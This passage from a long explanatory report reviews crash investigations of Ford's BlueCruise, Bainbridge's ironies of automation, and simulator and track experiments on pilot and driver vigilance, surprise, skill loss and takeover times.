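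Euro NCAP also tests whether a car can detect a phone held against the upper left or upper right of the steering wheel. It is unclear whether this would cover a phone at the very top, as in the Philadelphia crash. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checks whether monitoring systems notice a driver holding a phone-shaped object. It also tries to defeat them, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. The IIHS rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so such weaknesses are probably not limited to Ford.

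### Recommendations and responses

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who were distracted and relied too much on the automation. Alcohol was a further cause in Philadelphia. The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system count accumulated short glances, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and issue alerts sooner. It also asked Ford to allow less speeding and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch the braking off.

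The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 automation, and to require that these cars record how the automation was working and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. This recommendation comes closest to addressing the gap between road and sensors.

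The NTSB (2026) issued these recommendations on 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days. According to CBT News, Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Software updates may not be enough, since the NTSB found that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

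NHTSA had opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. NHTSA found four more collisions in which Fords with partial automation hit stopped or slow vehicles or other objects in their lane. Two of them involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise. Owners also described having to brake hard when cruise control failed to slow for traffic. The agency planned to study both the sensors' limits and drivers' ability to respond when a situation exceeds those limits. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), sent to Ford that June, requested more information about the system.

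### Whether stricter alerts change behaviour

Drivers may learn to respond to alerts without watching the road. Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, described a study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of alerts over time and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. The San Antonio driver's return to the screen after two chimes fits this pattern, as do the brief touches of the wheel at Williston.

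Stricter rules would limit this tactic without ending it. Under the Euro NCAP rules, a driver could look away for 2.9 seconds, watch the road for 2 seconds to reset the count, and repeat. They would be looking away 59 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent under Ford's rule, and each look at the road would be long enough to give them a reasonable chance of noticing a stopped car. This is a substantial improvement, but following the rules still would not show that the driver has understood what is ahead.

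The NTSB considers it a stronger approach to design automation that keeps drivers involved in the first place. One method is shared steering, in which the car holds its lane less precisely and yields more easily to the driver's hands. Research the NTSB cites found that this kept drivers more engaged, whereas newer systems that steered for longer without interruption led drivers to do more things other than driving. Shared steering works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel, so a hands-free system cannot use it.

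## Experiments on monitoring, surprise and loss of skill

Driver monitoring is meant to keep people attentive to a machine that rarely needs their help. More than forty years ago, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people cannot stay attentive in this way for long, and that even an attentive operator may lack the knowledge and skill to take over. Experiments can test these claims separately, and they support some parts of her argument better than others.

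### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable try to replace them with automation. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, typically watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong. But automation removes the everyday work from which operators learned to do those tasks. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant, yet the operator has had less practice.

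Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

An operator who runs a process by hand has a mental picture of its current state and what it will do next. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over quickly must act without it. General knowledge of how the plant works also becomes harder to recall when people seldom use it.

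Physical skill fades too. Experienced operators can change a setting with few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. She also reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations of operators would never acquire.

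Her remedies depended on how much time a failure allows. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the automation should stop it. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When a failure develops more slowly, thoroughly practised manual responses can give operators more time. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

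### Attention

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance. In Mackworth's best-known task, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They had nothing else to do, whereas most operators have other work competing for their attention.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied that more realistic case. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every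 10 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. This suggests that participants could monitor the system but gave their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but they show that monitoring can deteriorate sooner when people have other tasks.

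Experience does not seem to prevent complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not cure it. Bainbridge warned that if designers made automation fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it.

### Understanding

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied what happens after automation fails, using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening around them. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People who are given a decision can accept it without examining the situation, as they would have to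 if they worked it out themselves.

The loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept. This suggests leaving them some of the decisions, a remedy that does not require constant vigilance. In the takeover sum from the first section, the time needed to understand the situation and choose a response should be shorter for a person who has been making decisions along the way.

### Skill

Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to fade, but airline pilots seem to lose them unevenly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which navigates along a route the pilots enter in advance. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand on basic instruments, but only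 two still practised it even occasionally with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

They still flew fairly well by hand. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 18 of 96 tasks when flying by hand and in 4 of 48 with the autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

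Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven misidentified the point where they had to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots still knew how to operate the older radio navigation equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

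The researchers also created instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter. All five who did not check strayed more than 300 ft from their assigned altitude. Another fault blocked the air-pressure system and made every airspeed reading wrong, much as ice did on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots set off the stall warning. Fourteen of the 16 correctly lowered the nose in response to the first warning, but half of the group went on to trigger between 4 and 13 warnings.

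An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, but only 7 per cent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), and mind-wandering statistically accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. For example, weaker navigators may find it harder to stay focused.

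The study also did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost. Stronger evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. They retained their aircraft-control skills well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots continue to supervise the automation.

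Even hand-flying depends on practice to some extent. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, tested 57 Airbus pilots with contrasting levels of practice and training, and found that these significantly affected how well the pilots flew on basic instruments. This is compatible with the study by Casner and colleagues, which counted only fairly large errors, such as a speed more than 10 knots off, so a pilot could become less precise without making an error large enough to count.

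Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and cautioned that their findings might not hold if future pilots received less of that training.

### Surprise

A person may know how to handle a failure and still not do so when it comes unexpectedly. EASA warns that pilots may abandon well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind". *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening, from surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations. A loud noise can startle someone who was expecting it, and a slow fault can surprise someone without startling them.

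In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues gave 45 airline pilots an unexpected stall in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots had just been briefed on stall recovery, but they believed they were flying a routine approach to get used to the simulator. At 2,100 ft, the experimenters introduced a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds, which cut the airspeed and stalled the aircraft. Only 10 pilots followed the recovery procedure correctly, and only 19 held the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot said "get the nose down, get the nose down" without doing it, and explained afterwards that he had known what to do but could not make himself do it.

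The scoring was strict and the tailwind extreme, so these figures may exaggerate how badly pilots would do in a more ordinary stall. The pilots did not face the same event when expecting it, so we cannot tell how many errors came from surprise.

Landman and colleagues made that comparison. Twenty airline pilots experienced the same simulated stall twice, once after a warning and once when they thought a different part of the experiment had begun. Half met the unexpected stall first. The researchers scored four parts of the recovery:

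| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots performed fewer of these actions correctly when surprised, six did equally well and none did better. The pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, partly because the experimenters had just asked them to look away from the flight displays. On scales from 0 to 10, their average rating for surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4, while anxiety rose from 3.3 to 4.1, which was not statistically significant. The results suggest that surprise can disrupt a procedure without much additional fear, though a real emergency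 would probably add fear as well.

However, all 20 pilots recovered the aircraft, and many made errors even when they knew the stall was coming. The researchers had not trained them to full proficiency and could not rule out that thorough training would protect against surprise.

The same team then studied how to train pilots for surprise. Two groups of 10 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft. In one group, pilots knew which failure was coming and practised it repeatedly in the same form. In the other, the types of failure alternated, the details varied, and pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups then had to land after an unfamiliar combination of engine and rudder failures. Nine of the 10 pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the 10 with predictable training.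 Four of the pilots with predictable training lost control in the air.

The varied training did not make pilots better at handling surprise in general. When the airspeed indicator began giving false readings, a fault neither group had practised, the groups did about equally well. Varied practice seems to have given pilots a better understanding of how engine and rudder failures affect an aircraft, which they could apply to a new combination. The tests followed soon after the training, so they cannot show how long the benefit lasts. Even so, the benefit is a strong argument against relying on predictable exercises like those the Air France pilots had practised.

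### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If automation weakens attention, understanding and skill, people should cope worse with a failure when the system had been doing more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They base it on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them co-wrote.

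The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by their degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given task, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The researchers then measured whether performance rose or fell with this ranking, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, it is

*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs*

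where each pair consists of two systems from the same experiment. If the more automated system always gives the better result, τ is +1. If it always gives the worse result, τ is −1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

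More automation therefore tended to help while it worked but to make its failures harder to manage. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The averages measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation would add.

The trade-off looked much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured such performance, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's findings on active decisions.

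Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the results applied to complex workplaces. They tested the predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, and did not find the trade-off. Their doubts had grown over a series of control-room experiments dating back to 1997, listed in their 2018 paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a response to another critic, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple tasks cannot reliably predict how people will perform in a control room.

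Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test because of limitations in its simulation, measures and results. They have a point, since failing to find an effect in a complicated simulation is weak evidence that none exists. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis does not establish the effect for experienced crews either. The trade-off is a good reason to test how a crew copes when its automation fails, though it does not reliably predict the result.

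Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also found benefits from high automation in a realistic setting. As automation increased, people in a complex control environment felt their workload was lower, during both normal and disrupted operations. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. However, a disruption to the work is different from a failure of the automation, so these findings don't contradict the lumberjack effect.

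Researchers could make progress by testing novices and experts on the same failures. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has taken a similar approach to ordinary control-room tasks. It ran three large experiments on novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

### From frequent failures to rare ones

A pilot may meet a particular automation failure once in a career, or never. Failures are more frequent in these experiments. In Parasuraman and colleagues' task, they happened often enough for people to adjust to the routine's reliability within 20 minutes, and Casner and colleagues gave each pilot three instrument faults in one day. People in such experiments also tend to expect trouble, as the drivers in Mole and colleagues' steering trials did.

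Experiments on attention and surprise therefore probably make people look better prepared than they would be at work. Rare signals are harder to notice, as the hazard studies cited in the BlueCruise investigation showed, and people have much longer to become complacent during years of trouble-free operation than during an experiment. Experiments on skill may have the opposite bias when the participants are students, because students lack the experience that might help a professional recover.

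These biases matter less when an experiment compares two designs or training methods under the same conditions. The advantage of varied training, for example, is useful to know even if neither group's success rate would be the same in a real aircraft. It is much harder to establish how often a person will fail when a rare emergency occurs. If *n* people all cope with a surprise, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result, at the 95 per cent confidence level, comes from the same calculation that gave one in five for the 13 airspeed failures before Air France 447:

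*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Researchers would need 299 people to all succeed to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. They cannot test the same few people repeatedly, because someone who has just met a failure is more likely to expect another. Even if all 45 pilots in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had followed the procedure, the result would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent.

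## Experiments on how drivers take over

Researchers have measured takeovers in automated cars in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Most test announced handovers. Fewer test silent failures, which come without a takeover request. In those experiments, some drivers crash while looking straight at the obstacle.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself along a motorway while the driver does something distracting. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the car issues a takeover request, and the driver has a few seconds to brake or steer around the obstacle. An influential early example is *“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013).

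The drivers sat in a full-size car on a moving platform at BMW, travelling at a simulated 120 km/h (75 mph). The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. The drivers then did a visual task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded as the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal an accident in the lane. Some drivers had 5 seconds before reaching it and the others had 7. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and received no alert.

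| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The takeover times for this experiment come from a review by Liang and colleagues. Drivers given two extra seconds spent about 0.8 of them deciding what to do and 1.2 on the manoeuvre. They braked less often and were more likely to steer smoothly into the next lane. With only 5 seconds, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

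Peak acceleration measures how hard a driver braked or swerved. A car's tyres can manage roughly 10 m/s² on a dry road, so the drivers taking over from automation used much more of the available grip than those already driving by hand. The difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant, and Gold and colleagues analysed only 28 drivers in the automated condition. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that takeovers make driving rougher than it is that two more seconds solve the problem.

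### Fast takeovers and good ones

Takeover quality describes what the driver does with the car after the first deliberate input, where takeover time ends. Researchers assess it from crashes, the force of braking and steering, checks of the mirrors, and the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre:

*time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed*

Drivers can take over quickly but poorly. Only a minority of the drivers in the BMW simulator looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues pointed out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused an accident in either group.

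*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study of 32 people in which the automation reached its limit in a bend. Drivers took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. Every driver ended up in the oncoming lane, even though these times are well below the average in most takeover experiments.

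Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the literature, and some of them conflict. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as the sign of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and can endanger the traffic behind. Two studies could therefore rate the same takeover differently.

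### Takeovers without time pressure

Many handovers would be routine, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton argued in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that researchers had concentrated on emergencies and that designers relied too heavily on mean and median takeover times. They asked 26 people aged 20 to 52 to resume control of a simulated car at 70 mph when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The car would have travelled about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

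Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure typically take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control than drivers in a hurry. They may use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they touch the controls, and many could respond faster if they had to. However, the car may have difficulty distinguishing a driver who is calmly getting ready from one who has not noticed the request.

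### What 129 studies found

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds used earlier comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) of 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They compared pairs of conditions within each study, looked for correlations across all the studies, and combined both kinds of information in one statistical model. The within-study comparisons are the best evidence of cause and effect because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

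| Comparison within the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Task with a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Request with sound instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

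The figure for sound comes from five or fewer studies, but sounds and vibrations also sped up takeovers in the combined model. A driver who is reading can easily miss an icon.

Handheld devices delayed takeovers much more than visual tasks in general did. One likely reason is that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended that drivers not use handheld devices when a takeover might be urgent, and suggested a mounted display as safer. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

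Urgency had a large effect in all three analyses. For a distracted driver whose hands are free and who hears a takeover request, the model predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds when a collision is at most 8 seconds away and 3.43 seconds when there is no pressing danger. A short takeover time can therefore reflect a dangerous situation as well as a capable driver.

Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that the published average takeover times are too low for a driver's first real request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of them had already practised. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to set a safe time budget.

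### Why the average misleads

Crash risk depends on the slowest drivers, whose takeover times the average does not directly measure. In the meta-analysis, studies with longer average takeover times also tended to have larger standard deviations, meaning that individual times were more spread out (the correlation was 0.82). Anything that slows the average driver is therefore likely to slow the slowest drivers even more.

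An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long tail of high values, and that the standard deviation is half the average. The share of drivers who have made no deliberate input after *t* seconds is then

*share = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)*

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, σ is 0.472 and μ is ln(average) − σ²/2. One group of drivers in the example has the average from the meta-analysis, 2.72 seconds. The other has an average of 3.6 seconds, close to what one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues found for young drivers who had been reading (3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79).

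| Share of drivers (illustrative) | Average 2.72 s | Average 3.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| No input within 7 seconds | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| No input within 10 seconds | 0.14% | 0.8% |
| Too late to stop with a 7-second budget | 9% | 22% |
| Too late to stop with a 10-second budget | 0.8% | 3% |

The last two rows allow for braking. Stopping from 120 km/h at 7 m/s² takes 79 metres, which the car would cover in 2.4 seconds at full speed. A driver with a 7-second budget must therefore start braking hard within 4.6 seconds.

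The slower group takes only a third longer on average, but about four times as many of its drivers miss the 7-second time budget. Even when the average response time is 3.6 seconds, one driver in 20 does nothing within the 7 seconds, and more than one in five cannot stop in time.

Real results could be better than the table implies, because drivers who can steer around the obstacle do not need to stop. They could also be worse, because drivers given more time tend to take longer to respond, which may reduce the benefit of a longer time budget. The far end of the distribution is the least certain part. A driver who has fallen asleep should not be modelled with the same distribution as one who is slow to put down a tablet, and an experiment with a few dozen people cannot measure a failure rate of 0.14 per cent.

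### Drivers who waited for the car to act

A time budget doesn't help if the car never issues a request. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested this case with a real car on a track near Gothenburg, using supervised automation that left responsibility with the driver. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed the responses of 76 of the drivers.

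Each participant supervised the car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, a technique known as Wizard of Oz. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they must intervene when necessary. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received reminders. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

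At the end of the drive, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary object about 60 metres ahead, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The drivers had 3 seconds to react, and the test car neither braked nor warned them. The object had also been briefly visible from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they reached it.

Twenty-one drivers hit the object and 55 avoided it, according to slides by Volvo researcher Ljung Aust (2020), *How do we know the driver is in the loop*. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), which covers a subset of the participants, reports that many of those who crashed had their eyes on the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to crash rates or response times. Some drivers without that requirement crashed before reaching for the wheel.

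Afterwards, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. All of them reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. They had apparently seen the object and waited for the car to respond.

The test was demanding because a driver who braked at 7 m/s² would have needed 27 metres to stop, which left about 1.7 seconds to react. Lack of time cannot fully explain the crashes, because none of the drivers with low trust crashed under the same conditions. But drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may well explain the mistake by saying that they trusted the car. The researchers also did not assign people to high or low trust, so those with low trust may simply have been more careful drivers.

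These results are a problem for remedies that monitor only gaze. The stricter alerts that the NTSB wanted after the BlueCruise crashes would warn a driver who is looking at a screen, but not one who sees a stationary car ahead and expects the automation to brake, because a camera can detect where drivers are looking but not what they expect the car to do.

Gaze can still give some early warning. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half-hour before the test. Other warning signs were slow responses to attention reminders and an unusually strong concentration of gaze on the centre of the road, which a simple monitoring system would count as good behaviour. A system that tracks these patterns over a whole drive could identify some at-risk drivers whom a snapshot of gaze just before the hazard would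 miss.

In a simulator study by Louw (2016), different methods of taking drivers' attention off the road changed where they first looked when asked to attend to a developing hazard. Those differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed.

Explaining the limits more clearly to drivers may not be enough, since the Volvo drivers had been told about them and many still expected the car to act. Having the car brake or warn the driver is more reliable, but this works only if the car detects the object.

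### Requests that come before the hazard

In later tests, a takeover request before the same kind of event reduced the crash rate to zero. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) reports four experiments with Wizard-of-Oz cars on a test track and public roads. Every participant who experienced automated driving responded to the takeover requests, and most then drove about as well as in a manual baseline. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor manoeuvres seen in simulators.

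Real cars may produce better takeovers than simulators, but drivers on the test track were also asked to take over earlier. In the BMW experiment, the tone sounded just as the obstacle appeared, so drivers had to regain control and avoid a collision at the same time. On the test track, the request came before the hazard was visible, so drivers could finish taking over first. Pipkorn attributes the better results to both the test environment and the assumptions in each experiment about what the automation could do.

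Drivers can be steering, and count as having taken over, while still working out what the traffic is doing. On public roads, drivers taking over from automation looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after the request to take over. Some of their glances away from the road went to the instrument panel as they worked out how to switch the automation off.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

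Researchers have recommended fixed time budgets of anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the traffic, the drivers and the measure of success. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, a figure that UN rules also use. Liang and colleagues argue in their review that no fixed budget can suit everyone and that cars should calculate one for each situation:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer*

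The buffer is the time left to steer or brake after the driver's first deliberate input. The same team ran a simulator experiment to find out how long it should be (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Fifty-seven drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h with a 7-second time budget, in varying traffic and while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic the drivers braked harder, felt less safe and were less satisfied with their performance.

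Takeovers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had the best results. Every driver had 7 seconds, so a buffer of that length meant that the driver had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Because the researchers did not set the buffer themselves, the finding could mean that quick drivers also drive well, or that people respond quickly when the situation is easy. It does not show that a slow driver would do equally well with the same buffer.

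The researchers also asked drivers how much time they would have liked, and used the answers to derive a rule. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver who needs 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one who needs 5 would get 10.3. Oddly, the rule gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 would get only 8.4.

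The average error in matching drivers' stated preferences was 13 per cent smaller with the rule than with a fixed 7 seconds. This comparison does not measure whether the rule would make drivers safer, and nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive time budget.

The car still has to predict which drivers will be unusually slow, and they are the hardest to predict from typical behaviour. It also has to detect the problem early enough. At 100 km/h, a time budget of 10.3 seconds requires 286 metres of warning, which is feasible for a motorway exit on a map but not for a vehicle that suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues therefore intend their method mainly for situations that are not time-critical. Adaptive budgets could make planned handovers safer and more comfortable, but they would not help with an undetected exit.

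### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators allow researchers to stage collisions that would be unethical on a road, but participants know they cannot get hurt, so they may take more risks than usual or feel less need to hurry. Simulated motion and images can also make it harder to judge whether an object is stationary or how the car is responding.

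These features could make people look slower or clumsier than they would be on the road. Other features make them look better. Participants know they are in an experiment about automated driving, and they often practise the takeover first. In the adaptive-budget experiment, the automation drove for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, which left participants little time to become complacent.

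Test tracks add real motion and some sense of danger, but not the consequences of a real crash. The Volvo drivers were heading for an inflatable car or a garbage bag, with a safety driver and a test leader behind them. Some drivers may have assumed that someone would step in before anything serious happened.

Long exposure to automation, and the habituation that follows, is the hardest condition to reproduce. Drivers in the BMW simulator had used the automation for about 14 minutes when the request came, and those on the Volvo track had used it for 30. In *Do you trust me?*, a Wizard-of-Oz study with a real car, participants drove on public roads for a couple of hours. When the car then swerved to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard, most of them did not intervene. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they had not measured trust directly, and not intervening was reasonable because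 the car was already avoiding the hazard.

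## Records of ordinary flights and drives

Airline crews and commuters experience years of trouble-free automation, which experimenters struggle to reproduce. Records of their ordinary trips include successful handovers as well as failed ones, so they might show how often people succeed as a fallback. Most of these records, however, measure something slightly different from that success rate.

### What accident files leave out

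Suppose that one system hands control to people a million times a year, and they mishandle one handover in 100,000. Another does so only 1,000 times a year, but people mishandle one in 100. Each system produces ten accidents a year. The ten reports on each might read much alike, although people are 1,000 times more likely to fail at any given handover from the system that rarely asks for help. The quantity of interest is

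*failure rate = failed handovers ÷ all handovers*

and accident files supply only the numerator.

Leaving out successes also distorts judgements about causes. According to a NASA study, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), analysts implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, and planners have used this figure to justify reducing the pilot's role. Uber, for example, named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths when it planned its air taxis, and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. That conclusion follows only if automation would also cope on the flights that pilots currently save, which accident files do not include.

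Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one that Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Wald argued that Allied bombers needed more armour where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The military had at first assumed that the armour should go where the holes were clustered. Accident investigators have the opposite sample, the aircraft that did not return, so they learn much less about what keeps the others safe.

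### Malfunctions that pilots manage

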